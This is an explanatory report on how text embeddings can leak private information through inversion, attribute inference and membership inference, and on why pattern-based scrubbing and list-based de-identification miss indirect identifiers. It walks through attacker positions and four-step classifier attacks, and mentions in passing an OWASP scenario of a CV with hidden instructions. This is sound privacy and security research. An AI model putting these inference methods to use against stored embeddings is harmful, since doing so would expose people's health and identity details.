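# Recovering private text from embeddings and the limits of pattern-based scrubbing

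## How embeddings and text scrubbing work

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots use embeddings to find relevant text quickly. Scrubbing is the automatic removal or masking of identifying details in a text, such as names and telephone numbers. Organisations apply both to text about people, and often treat the result as safer to store or share than the original. Whether it is safer depends on how much of a text someone can reconstruct from its embedding (embedding inversion) and how easily someone can link a scrubbed text to the person it describes (re-identification).

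### From text to numbers

An encoder is the model that computes an embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual steps. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. Each vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". At this point, a text with more tokens has more vectors.

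The last step, pooling, merges the word vectors into one. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) defines pooling as a weighted sum, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and αᵢ is its weight. Equal weights give a plain average. Some encoders instead put all the weight on one special token that serves as a summary.

Each encoder produces vectors of a fixed length, whatever the length of the text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used three encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*: GTR-base, a freely downloadable model that outputs 768 numbers; Mistral's mistral-embed, which outputs 1,024; and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outputs 1,536. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, says text-embedding-3-small accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so a five-word note and a ten-page letter both become 1,536 numbers. The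 guide's sample output begins −0.0069, −0.0053. Nobody can read a diagnosis from those numbers by eye, which partly explains why embeddings look harmless.

The numbers get their meaning from training, in which developers show the encoder related texts and adjust it until it places them close together. Encoders differ in which texts they are trained to treat as related. Baidya points out that an encoder trained to match paraphrases may put a question some distance from its correct answer, because the two use such different words.

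"Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text:

- "My knee hurts" → a = (3, 4, 0)
- "Pain in the knee joint" → b = (4, 3, 0)
- "The train leaves at noon" → c = (3, 0, 4)

We compare two embeddings by multiplying their numbers position by position, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For a it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, and b and c also have length 5.

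- cos(a, b) = (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- cos(a, c) = (3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 9/25 = 0.36
- cos(b, c) = (4×3 + 3×0 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48

The two sentences about knees score highest. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. A vector's length doesn't affect the score, so doubling b to (8, 6, 0) leaves its similarity to a at 0.96. OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

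### Why organisations store embeddings, and who can see them

A search over embeddings can match the query "knee hurts" to a document that mentions only "joint pain", which a keyword search would miss. The operator embeds every document once and keeps the vectors, then embeds each query as it arrives and returns the documents with the most similar vectors. Comparing a query with millions of vectors one by one would take too long, so operators use a vector database, which builds an index and checks only a small part of the collection that is likely to contain close matches. This method occasionally misses the best match.

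Chatbots that look things up work the same way, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The security company UpGuard (2025) gives the example of a hotel website that stores short texts about opening hours and amenities. When a visitor asks about hours, the database finds the stored sentence closest to the question, and a language model turns that sentence into a conversational reply. The same kind of database could also hold embeddings of support tickets or patient letters.

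Long documents are split into chunks because encoders have a maximum input length. The chunks can be very short. In Baidya's tests, search quality levelled off once chunks reached 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. This matters for privacy because short texts are the easiest to reconstruct, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) found in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*.

Many vector databases keep the original text next to its embedding. Morris and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which the customer sends only embeddings to a hosting company. For each search, the company's server returns the matching document's index number, and the customer looks up the text on its own machine. Inversion is mainly a threat to this second arrangement, because an intruder who finds the text stored with the embeddings doesn't need to reconstruct it.

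The hosting company is the most obvious outsider with access, since it stores the vectors and runs the searches. If a customer uses a commercial encoder over the internet, a second company, the encoder's provider, receives the text itself before it is embedded.

Intruders can also obtain embeddings, sometimes with little effort. UpGuard surveyed the internet in April 2025 and found 1,170 reachable databases running Chroma, a popular open-source vector database. Of these, 406 returned data without a login. According to Chroma's documentation, authentication is off unless the operator turns it on. Most of the 406 held little beyond experiments, but one contained customer support chats and another exposed personal details of people who make content for the design platform Canva. Later that year, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, reported 2,500 exposed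 Chroma servers. The researchers used a language model to sort a sample of the documents by type, and personally identifiable information was among the ten most common categories. No human checked the sorting, and the researchers advise taking it with "a large pinch of salt". Chroma stores text as well as vectors, so an attacker could read the text on these servers without inverting the embeddings, but the cases show how an attacker might obtain a collection of embeddings.

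A third possibility is another customer of the same service, since hosting companies commonly run one system for many clients. *Implement multitenancy*, a guide from the hosting company Pinecone, recommends storing each client's data in a separate "namespace", partly to lower the risk of a bug that searches the wrong client's data. The guide also describes a looser set-up in which all clients' documents share one namespace and only a filter applied at search time keeps them apart.

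OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers and inversion under a single heading, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The 2026 edition keeps the heading, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Some owners publish their embeddings deliberately. OpenAI's guide says customers may share embeddings online because they own them, but that answer doesn't address what a stranger could learn from the published vectors.

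### What an attacker may hold

Studies of inversion make quite different assumptions about what the attacker has, and a result obtained under one assumption may be weak evidence about what happens under another. The encoder is a function φ that turns a text x into a vector e = φ(x), and the attacker, who has e, tries to recover x.

Someone who has copied a table of vectors can compare them and find records that contain nearly the same text, but nothing in the table links any vector to a word. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) compared published inversion attacks and found that every attack on their list needs more than the vectors.

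**Text and embedding pairs.** A leaked backup may contain some texts together with their vectors. An attacker can train a model on these pairs to recover text from vectors, then apply it to vectors whose text is missing. TEIA, one of the attacks compared by Raelijohn and colleagues, needs only a small leaked set of pairs and does not use the encoder.

**The ability to query the encoder.** This is the strongest of these positions, and it is often easy to reach because anyone with an account can send text to a commercial encoder. An attacker who can query the encoder can create pairs of texts and embeddings without any leak. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at 2023 prices. At the rate in OpenAI's guide for text-embedding-3-small, the same job would cost about $7. The attacker can also test and revise guesses by embedding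 each one and computing its cosine similarity to the stolen vector. If the similarity reaches exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original, because two different texts very rarely share an embedding.

An attacker can query an encoder without seeing its internal workings, which researchers call black-box access. Elaasar and Lopes assume in their study that the attacker has this kind of access and can send the encoder any text, has the vectors, and knows which encoder produced them. Knowing the encoder may be a weak requirement. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider who sees only which documents a search system returns, with no vectors, scores or ranking, can identify the encoder from a list of known candidates.

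### How researchers score a reconstruction

Inversion studies mostly report three scores. Take the sentence "Maria Lopez still suffers from leukaemia" and two reconstructions, each with one of the six words wrong:

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez still suffers from asthma | no | 83 | 76 |
| Maria Lopez now suffers from leukaemia | no | 83 | 0 |

Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to the original, so both of these count as failures. Morris and colleagues count only perfect matches, but Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and strip whitespace, so they would count "maria lopez still suffers from leukaemia" as a match.

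Token F1 compares the words and ignores their order. It combines precision (the share of reconstructed words that occur in the original) with recall (the share of original words that the reconstruction recovers). If each word counts as one token, both are 5/6 here, so F1 is also 5/6, or about 83 on a scale of 100. A reconstruction with all six correct words in the wrong order would score 100.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. With "asthma" at the end, 5 of 6 single words match, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root: (5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^¼ = (1/3)^¼ ≈ 0.76. It also penalizes reconstructions that are too short, but this one isn't. When the wrong word is the third, every four-word sequence contains it, so the last fraction and the whole score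 are zero. Software often softens this by smoothing the formula or pooling the counts over a whole test set.

The second row is worrying because it reveals the name and the disease, even though it scores lower than the first on BLEU and no better on the other two scores. None of the three scores measures how sensitive the recovered words are, so some studies also count recovered names.

### Scrubbing and identifiers

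Scrubbing software usually combines two methods. It uses regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, to find details with a fixed format. A pattern such as "three digits, hyphen, two digits, hyphen, four digits" catches American social security numbers, and similar patterns catch email addresses and card numbers. Personal names have no fixed format, so the software finds them with named-entity recognition (NER), a model trained on annotated examples to label text as categories such as people, places and organisations. The software then deletes what it has found or replaces it with a placeholder. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) describes the common practice for medical records, in which the detector looks for predefined categories and the software masks every hit in the same way, regardless of how much that detail adds to the privacy risk.

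Suppose a clinic's notes contain this sentence: "Maria Lopez, 41, the only vet in Oban, rang from 01632 960142 about her leukaemia." A scrubber might produce: "NAME, 41, the only vet in PLACE, rang from PHONE about her leukaemia."

The name and telephone number are direct identifiers, each of which points to one person by itself. Her age, job and town are quasi-identifiers, or indirect identifiers, which can identify someone only in combination. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) also lists email addresses, bank accounts and medical record numbers as direct identifiers, and states that removing direct identifiers is not enough to rule out re-identification. In the example, the age and job remain after scrubbing, and they may be enough to identify her to anyone who knows roughly where the clinic is. Scrubbers can also generalise a detail instead of deleting it, for example by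 turning "41" into "in her forties". But they have to detect the detail first, and every tool tested in *RAT-Bench* (2026) often missed indirect identifiers.

Data are pseudonymous if codes or invented names have replaced the identifying details, but a key or other extra information can still link the data to the person. For example, a hospital has pseudonymous records if it writes "patient 4471" in place of a name and keeps a list matching numbers to names. Data are anonymous if nobody can realistically link them back to a person, though the law has its own tests for what "realistically" means.

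If an organisation both scrubs and embeds a text, the order matters. If it scrubs first, the encoder never receives the details that the scrubber caught. If it embeds the original and scrubs only the stored copy, the vector is still computed from the sentence containing Maria Lopez's name.

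## The main views on whether embeddings and scrubbed text are safe to share

Many companies that store embeddings assume that the vectors are inherently private because nobody can read them. Elaasar and Lopes point out that a firm may keep only the vectors to comply with a data-minimisation policy, which tells it to hold no more personal information than it needs, and may still be holding recoverable text. Seputis, Li, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, note that people have traditionally seen sending embeddings instead of raw text as a way to preserve privacy.

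Research on inversion has made that assumption hard to defend. The live disagreement is about what should replace it.

### Protecting embeddings exactly like text

Morris and colleagues concluded that organisations should protect embeddings as they would protect the raw text, "technically and perhaps legally". Their attack, Vec2Text, reconstructed most of the short passages in their main test word for word. They saw "a sort of equivalence" between embeddings and raw text because both leak similar amounts of sensitive information. If they are right, anyone who must anonymise a letter before sharing it would have to take the same care with its embedding.

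In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) argue that sharing the embeddings of confidential documents with another company is equivalent to sharing the documents. They conclude that owners should store such embeddings only in a vector database they fully trust, and should treat a leak of the embeddings as a leak of the documents.

They argue that even imperfect reconstruction is a threat, because someone who steals a company's vectors rarely needs the exact text. One confidential fact may be enough, and it is much easier to recover. In one of their examples, an email congratulating a colleague on a promotion came back as garbled English that still included the promotion and the new job title. They also argue that inversion no longer takes much skill or preparation. Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each encoder, while their own method works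 on encoders it wasn't trained on, so even "primitive adversaries" could use it.

John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov worked on both papers, so their conclusions are not independent. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge large gaps in their work. They did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, they assumed that the attacker could query the encoder, and they did not try an attacker who adapts to a defense. Their recommendation therefore goes beyond what they tested, since it also covers the embedding of a ten-page letter. It is easier to defend as a precaution, because an owner cannot take back a copied vector, and the copy will still exist when attacks improve.

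The precaution has a drawback. Some customers keep their text on their own systems and send only vectors to a hosting company, partly to avoid trusting the company with the text. On this view, they gain almost nothing from that arrangement.

### Treating the risk as real but conditional

Seputis and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, repeated the Vec2Text experiments using the models Morris and colleagues released. They confirmed the main results, with some discrepancies, and even recovered some passwords, which have no meaning for an encoder to capture. But they stress that Vec2Text is effective "under ideal conditions".

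Seputis and colleagues found that Vec2Text worked best on texts about as long as those its model was trained on, and much worse as the length moved away from that. Adding a little random noise to each vector, or storing its numbers less precisely (quantization), also made reconstruction much worse in their tests and barely affected search. They prefer quantization because noise needs careful tuning, and too much of it ruins the search. They report that Zhuang and colleagues, who had also re-examined Vec2Text, found the same benefit with different quantization methods.

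Seputis and colleagues still call for caution with embeddings, and they accept that an attacker who knows about the quantization could train a model to work around it. A data owner persuaded by Zhang and colleagues would ask only whether they'd trust the recipient with the original text, while one persuaded by Seputis and colleagues might be more willing to share coarsely stored vectors of long reports than exact vectors of one-line support tickets.

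FINOS, the financial industry's open-source foundation, takes a similar position, but its reason rests more on the security around embeddings than on the embeddings themselves. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, an entry in its AI governance framework, warns that embeddings can expose sensitive information through inversion or inference, especially where access management, encryption and auditing are lacking. It groups embeddings with prompt logs and caches, which are also by-products of private text that people forget to protect.

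Companies that sell services around embeddings also have views, which may reflect their commercial interests. Pinecone advises giving each client a separate namespace, which treats privacy as a matter of keeping clients' data apart. OpenAI's advice on publishing embeddings treats it as a question of ownership. IronCore Labs, which sells encryption for embeddings, has the opposite incentive because it benefits when embeddings are seen as risky. It welcomed OWASP's addition of vector and embedding weaknesses to its 2025 list, calling it one of the most important additions.

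### OWASP's guidance

OWASP's lists are probably the nearest thing to a common position among security practitioners. In the 2025 entry, OWASP names inversion as one of five risks and states that attackers can recover "significant amounts of source information". It recommends four measures:

- Restrict who can reach which vectors, and partition the database between groups of users.
- Accept data only from verified sources, and audit the collection for planted or hidden content.
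- Review combined datasets, and tag their contents so that access rules can follow the tags.
- Keep logs of searches that nobody can alter, and watch them for suspicious behaviour.

OWASP's four measures are sensible ways to control who gets into the database and what goes into it. None of them alters the vectors through noise, quantization or encryption, so they offer little help once somebody has stolen a copy. The entry's three example scenarios describe a CV with hidden instructions, one group's documents turning up in another group's searches, and a chatbot that becomes less empathetic after its developers add retrieval. None involves inversion. On that subject, OWASP cites two papers that predate Vec2Text. When Morris and colleagues tested the attacks from those papers, neither reconstructed any passage exactly.

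In August 2026 OWASP moved the entry from eighth place to ninth out of ten. The lower rank means that other risks seemed more urgent, not necessarily that this one has shrunk. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking. The remaining quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Those records are likely to miss inversion, because an attacker who has copied a table of vectors can reconstruct the text on their own machine, where the victim can't see it.

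OWASP's second, longer catalogue, the *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, lists 21 data risks from a guide released in March 2026. It covers the subject at greater length, with separate entries for vector store security, data reconstruction, and the pitfalls of anonymisation.

### Asking who holds the data

Some people think the status of an embedding depends on who holds it. Like data protection law, they start from the person and ask whether someone can link the vector to a living individual, which is different from asking whether its words can be recovered. *10 Misunderstandings Related to Anonymisation*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the definition in EU law, under which data are anonymous if the person they concern "is not or no longer identifiable". Whether a person is identifiable can depend on the holder, because two organisations can have the same file but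 very different means of finding out whom it describes.

AesirX's *Pseudonymization after SRB/Deloitte* reports that the French regulator, CNIL, has drawn this kind of distinction between a firm that only received pseudonymous comments and IQVIA, which had designed the pseudonymisation and held much richer records of patients' treatment over time. The reasoning applies fairly easily to embeddings, though neither case was about them.

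Suppose a clinic stores the vector of each note beside a patient number and sends the table to a hosting company. The clinic can identify the patient in every row without inverting any vectors, because it has the list that matches numbers to names. The host doesn't have the list, so it could identify a patient only by recovering enough of a note to work out whom it describes. But an attacker could also perfectly reconstruct a sentence such as "The train leaves at noon" and learn nothing about anyone.

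This approach fits the facts of each case better than a blanket rule does, but a holder's means can change quickly without outsiders seeing it. The host in the example could open an account with the encoder's provider today and query the encoder at little cost. Zhang and colleagues would add that new attacks need less and less preparation, so a judgement about what a holder can do may become outdated while the data still exists.

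A company could still hold both positions, guarding vectors as carefully as text while arguing that the vectors aren't personal data in its hands.

### Scrubbing by list

The argument about scrubbing is older, and its best-known rule comes from American health law. Under the Safe Harbor method in HIPAA's privacy rule, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most dates and most places smaller than a state. It may then treat the records as de-identified if it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, the rule lets a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

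The case for the list is mostly practical. People who use it know when they have finished. A clerk or a program can apply it, an auditor can check the result, and two hospitals will treat similar records in much the same way. Hiring an expert instead costs money, and a second expert may disagree with the first. Many uses of data also don't require knowing who anyone is. The *De-Identification Handbook* from IHE, a body that promotes common standards in health software, describes de-identification as irreversibly removing the association between data and people so that others can reuse the data, for example to produce aggregate statistics. The handbook cites endorsements of the approach by NIST, the US standards agency, and by the office that enforces HIPAA's privacy rule.

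A list also suits software, because programmers can turn many of its entries into a pattern or a category for a name detector. Makers of such tools tend to be modest about them. Microsoft, for example, warns users of Presidio, its free detection tool, that it may not find everything and that they need other protections. Toolmakers argue that scrubbing cheaply removes a lot of exposure from far more text than people could read.

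The sentence about Maria Lopez, "41, the only vet in Oban", shows a limit of using a list. Safe Harbor would remove her name, telephone number and town but keep her age, since it removes only ages over 89. Occupation isn't on the list, so someone applying it literally would also keep "the only vet". But the last of the 18 entries covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and the US health department's guidance gives the example of a patient recorded as the current president of a state university. A careful reader would therefore remove "the only vet" too, but they would have to judge how much the phrase reveals in context, and a list is supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

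### Judging the whole text, or demanding a guarantee

Critics of lists think this judgement is the main part of the task. AEPD's two examples of indirect identifiers are where somebody was at a certain moment and an opinion about a certain topic. Nobody could list every opinion that might identify a person, and complaints, emails and therapy notes are full of opinions. Vitaly Shmatikov, who later worked on both inversion papers described above, and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2010 that any information that distinguishes one person from another can help to re-identify them. If so, no list is complete, and someone has to judge what the text as a whole reveals to a reader who already knows other things. The Text Anonymization Benchmark is based on much the same idea.

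In *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification*, ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, accepts that anonymisation techniques make identifying a person harder and less likely, but denies that they can guarantee it won't happen. ULD puts the word "anonymized" in quotation marks and writes of "identity-reduction" instead. An organisation that has reduced the risk still has to manage what remains after it shares the data.

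Some privacy researchers go further and ask for a mathematical guarantee. Judging whether a text is safe to share involves guessing what other people know, and they may learn more later. Differential privacy avoids this guess by limiting how much one input can change the probability of any output, whatever else an attacker knows. It does this by adding randomness, which makes the output less accurate.

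People who favour lists of identifiers to remove reasonably reply that a company with a million support tickets can't have an expert weigh each one, and that two experts would not always agree. They add that a hospital that waits for a guarantee may share nothing, which would hinder medical research somewhat. Their critics answer that a text can pass its audit and still identify someone. Both claims can be true, and how much each matters depends on how often scrubbed texts identify people.

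### The questions that divide them

Most of these disagreements turn on facts that researchers can test, and one turns on law.

1. **What can someone learn from a vector without reconstructing its text?** If a vector gives away a disease or a topic by itself, a poor reconstruction is little comfort.
2. **How much of the original text can an attacker reconstruct?** The claim that embeddings equal text is most in doubt for long documents, and a steep fall with length would favour the conditional view.
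3. **What access does an attacker need?** Protecting the encoder helps only if attacks depend on querying it.
4. **What do regular expressions and name detection miss?** Scrubbing by list can't work better than the software that finds the listed details.
5. **How do people re-identify someone from scrubbed text?** If jobs, ages and opinions are enough, even perfect detection of names would not settle the matter.
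6. **Do noise and quantization still work against an attacker who expects them?** Much of the case for cheap protection depends on this.
7. **What can differential privacy and encryption guarantee, and at what cost?** A guarantee has limited value if the search stops working or the text becomes unreadable.
8. **Does the law treat embeddings as personal data, and in whose hands?** The answer decides which duties a company has, whatever its engineers think of the risk.

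## What an embedding reveals without reconstructing the text

Someone who steals the embeddings of a clinic's notes may only want to know which patients have diabetes. Attribute inference means learning a fact like this about a text or its author without recovering the text. It is easier than inversion because the attacker has to choose among a few possible answers to one question, rather than work out every word.

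### How attribute inference works

The usual method relies on a classifier, a model that sorts vectors into categories. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The attacker collects some texts and labels each one with the attribute. If the question is whether a medical note mentions the head, a search for the word "head" produces the labels for free.
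2. The attacker sends the texts to the encoder and keeps the embeddings.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the label from the embedding.
4. The attacker runs the classifier on the stolen embeddings.

Some attributes, such as the author's age, rarely appear in the text. An attacker who wants to infer such an attribute must already know it for some authors.

The classifier can succeed because some numbers in an embedding are much more sensitive to a given concept than others. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) find these numbers by comparing sentences that mention a concept, such as a disease, with the same sentences after deleting the mention. They train a classifier to tell the two versions apart and penalise it for each number it uses, so it keeps only the most informative ones.

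A second method, zero-shot inference, needs no labelled examples. The attacker embeds the possible answers themselves and picks the one closest to the stolen vector. Take a patient who writes, "My sugar is still high after lunch, even with the metformin," and never names the illness. An imaginary encoder turns this into v = (2, 6, 3), which has length 7. The attacker embeds three diseases, and each of their vectors has length 3:

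- "diabetes" → (1, 2, 2), so the cosine similarity to v is (2×1 + 6×2 + 3×2) / (7×3) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95
- "asthma" → (2, 1, 2), so it is (2×2 + 6×1 + 3×2) / (7×3) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76
- "migraine" → (2, 2, −1), so it is (2×2 + 6×2 − 3×1) / (7×3) = 13/21 ≈ 0.62

An attacker can compare the embedding of a medical note with the embeddings of candidate labels, and infer from the closest label that the patient has diabetes. A search for the word "diabetes" would miss this if the note never used the word. One label will always be closest, even when none of them fits the note, so a careful attacker would also disregard low similarities. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports zero-shot inference from tweets and medical records that often beat a naive baseline, even though the researchers had first translated the vectors from one encoder's format into another's.

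### Evidence from older models

*Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) considers services such as a spam filter whose operator receives vectors of emails but never the emails. The researchers trained small neural networks to classify the sentiment or topic of a text, then trained a second network to predict the writer's gender and age group from each network's intermediate vector.

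On blog posts, where guessing would be right half the time, the second network got the writer's gender right in 63.9% of cases and the age group in 55.8%. Results on customer reviews were weaker. The network scored 61.8% on British reviewers' age, against 56.7% for always naming the more common group. It scored 75.2% on German reviewers' gender, the same as always naming the more common gender.

Those networks were built for a single task, but Pan and colleagues attacked eight general-purpose language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. In their medical test, they tried to infer which of ten body parts a short treatment description mentioned, since a phrase like "CT scan of blood vessel of head" reveals a good deal about where the patient is ill. Half the test descriptions for each body part mentioned it, so guessing would score 50%.

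The attack on BERT embeddings was right 99.8% of the time when the attacker had similar descriptions to train on. Without any, the attacker took restaurant reviews containing the word "salad", replaced it with words such as "head", and used a training method that helps a classifier carry over to a different kind of text. This version was right 74.8% of the time. The attacker doesn't need many similar descriptions. Against three versions of GPT-2, accuracy stayed above 90% with more than 100.

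The same researchers embedded 1,000 randomly generated Chinese identity numbers, which contain the holder's date of birth. They recovered the whole date from 22% of the BERT embeddings and 49% of those from another Google model, Transformer-XL, whereas guessing would almost never succeed.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, studied three kinds of leak, the first being the words of the input text. Using sentences from books, they recovered an unordered set of words from each embedding, mostly with an F1 between 0.5 and 0.7. Their best attack that only queried the encoder scored 0.74, and still scored 0.72 when trained on Wikipedia instead of books.

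The second was authorship. They trained a classifier on 10 to 50 labelled sentences by each of 100 to 800 authors, then used it to identify who had written a new sentence. With the leakiest embeddings, it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods, including a model trained on the sentences themselves. The encoders behind those embeddings had been trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. Because neighbouring sentences usually share an author, the embeddings captured authorship even though nobody had designed the encoders to recognise it. An attacker with other samples of a person's writing could therefore use style alone to identify that person as the writer of an anonymous complaint.

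The third leak concerned the encoder's training data, and comes under membership inference below.

### Newer models

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for summarising hospital notes. They tested whether vectors that such a system might store would reveal the patient's race as recorded by the hospital. The test had five categories of equal size, so guessing would score 20%.

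Classifiers predicting patients' race had a success rate of about 32% using the average of all the token vectors, which is how many encoders produce an embedding, and about 23% using only the last token's vector. A 32% success rate is too low to infer much about any one patient, but the researchers never gave the model the race field, so the classifiers must have picked up traces of race in the notes. A classifier that read human-written summaries scored 29.8%, so the averaged vector revealed roughly as much about race as readable text did. The researchers did not test commercial encoders because the rules for the patient data forbid sending it to outside services.

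An encoder that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a study of scans rather than text, compared five encoders. Classifiers inferred a patient's sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the encoder and the dataset. The encoders ranked differently for sex inference than for how easily an attacker could link scans of the same person.

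### Why a failed reconstruction is weak reassurance

Pan and colleagues also tried to turn their embeddings back into text with a standard decoder and recovered almost nothing useful, though their classifiers still worked. To recover a ten-word sentence from a 30,000-word vocabulary, a decoder has to find the right one among more than 10⁴⁴ possibilities, while a classifier that predicts whether a note mentions the head only has to choose between two answers.

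A decoder that does fairly well on each word will still usually fail to reproduce the whole sentence. If it gets each of ten words right with probability 0.8, independently, it reproduces the sentence only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, but it gets any one word, such as the name of a disease, right 80% of the time. A wrong word can also reveal the patient's condition. For example, replacing "metformin" with "insulin" gives the wrong drug but still suggests diabetes.

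Reconstruction scores can also exaggerate the danger. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) repeated Song and Raghunathan's word-recovery attacks on newer encoders and found that the attacks mainly predicted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). Li and colleagues therefore counted recovered named entities separately.

### Comparing an inference with a guess

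Pan and colleagues' test sets were evenly split between positive and negative examples, but a real collection probably won't be. Suppose one note in ten mentions the head, and a classifier is right 75% of the time both on notes that mention it and on notes that don't. Among 1,000 notes, it correctly flags 75 of the 100 that mention the head and wrongly flags 225 of the other 900, so only 75 of its 300 flags (25%) are right.

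The attacker's chance of being right about a note has risen from 10% to 25%. That would help someone choose whom to investigate further, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about any one patient. With a classifier that is 99.8% accurate, about 98% of the flags would be right. The two results from the medical test therefore differ much more in practice than they appear to.

Attackers may also know something that makes their guesses better than the base rate. He, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this for medical images in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and their reasoning applies equally to text. In their main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, and an attacker wants to know which patients have a chest tube. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so the diagnosis is already strong evidence of one. He and colleagues call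 this kind of inference imputation, and distinguish it from what the embedding adds.

AUROC measures the attack's success. It is the chance that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can reach at most ½ + |β|/2, where β is the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis minus the share of patients without a tube who have it. If those shares were 70% and 10%, β would be 0.6 and the attacker could reach 0.8 without looking at any embeddings. A score of 0.78 from an attack on the embeddings would then not be enough to show that they reveal anything about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

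Embeddings can still reveal private information even when an attack on them does worse than a prediction from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that removes the difference between the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube. An attack on all patients together was then worse at predicting who had a tube than the diagnosis alone, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still revealed who had one. A fair test of a clinic's notes would likewise compare patients within one department, since knowing the department already narrows down the illness.

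Another useful check is to run the same attack without the embedding. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) does this with an attacker that fills in hidden words. A language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so only the improvement from adding the embedding counts as a leak.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text belongs to a collection, which may be the texts whose embeddings are stored or the encoder's training data.

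An attacker who has copied the stored vectors and can query the encoder can check whether the collection contains a particular text by embedding that text and looking for an identical vector. They have to guess the exact wording, which is hopeless for a personal letter but much easier for a form letter that varies only in the patient's name and test result. If they find a merely similar vector, they learn only that the collection contains something on the same subject.

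Revealing whether a text was in the training data affects different people, those whose writing the developers used. This would matter if, for example, a hospital trained its own encoder on patients' letters and then let others use it. Song and Raghunathan's attack relies on training making the embeddings of neighbouring sentences more similar. If the embeddings of two consecutive sentences are unusually similar, the attacker guesses that the encoder saw them during training.

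The attacker's advantage is the share of training texts flagged correctly minus the share of other texts flagged by mistake. An attacker who flags 50% of training texts and 20% of other texts has an advantage of 0.3, and guessing gives 0. The advantage stayed below 0.1 for single pairs of sentences. It reached 0.3 for whole books, but only for books with unusual vocabulary, and only after the attacker had tuned the similarity measure on texts already known to be in or out of the training data. This leak is much weaker than the other two in the study.

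### Training an encoder to hide an attribute

Developers can try to remove an attribute from embeddings through adversarial training, in which they train the encoder alongside a simulated attacker. The attacker learns to predict the attribute from the embedding, and the encoder learns to perform its usual task while making the attacker fail. The encoder minimises L_task − λ·L_attack, where L_task is the prediction error on the usual task, L_attack is the attacker's prediction error, and λ sets how much weight hiding the attribute gets.

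Song and Raghunathan reported that this cut authorship inference by about 80% and barely affected the embeddings' usefulness. Pan and colleagues got worse results with a related method that alters finished embeddings. When it gave the most protection, the accuracy of a system that directs patients to the right hospital department fell from over 90% to around 25% for two of the models.

A defense can also look better than it is if developers judge it by the simulated attacker's failures. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, the simulated attacker's accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its embeddings:

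| Encoder's task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy, no defense | New classifier's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
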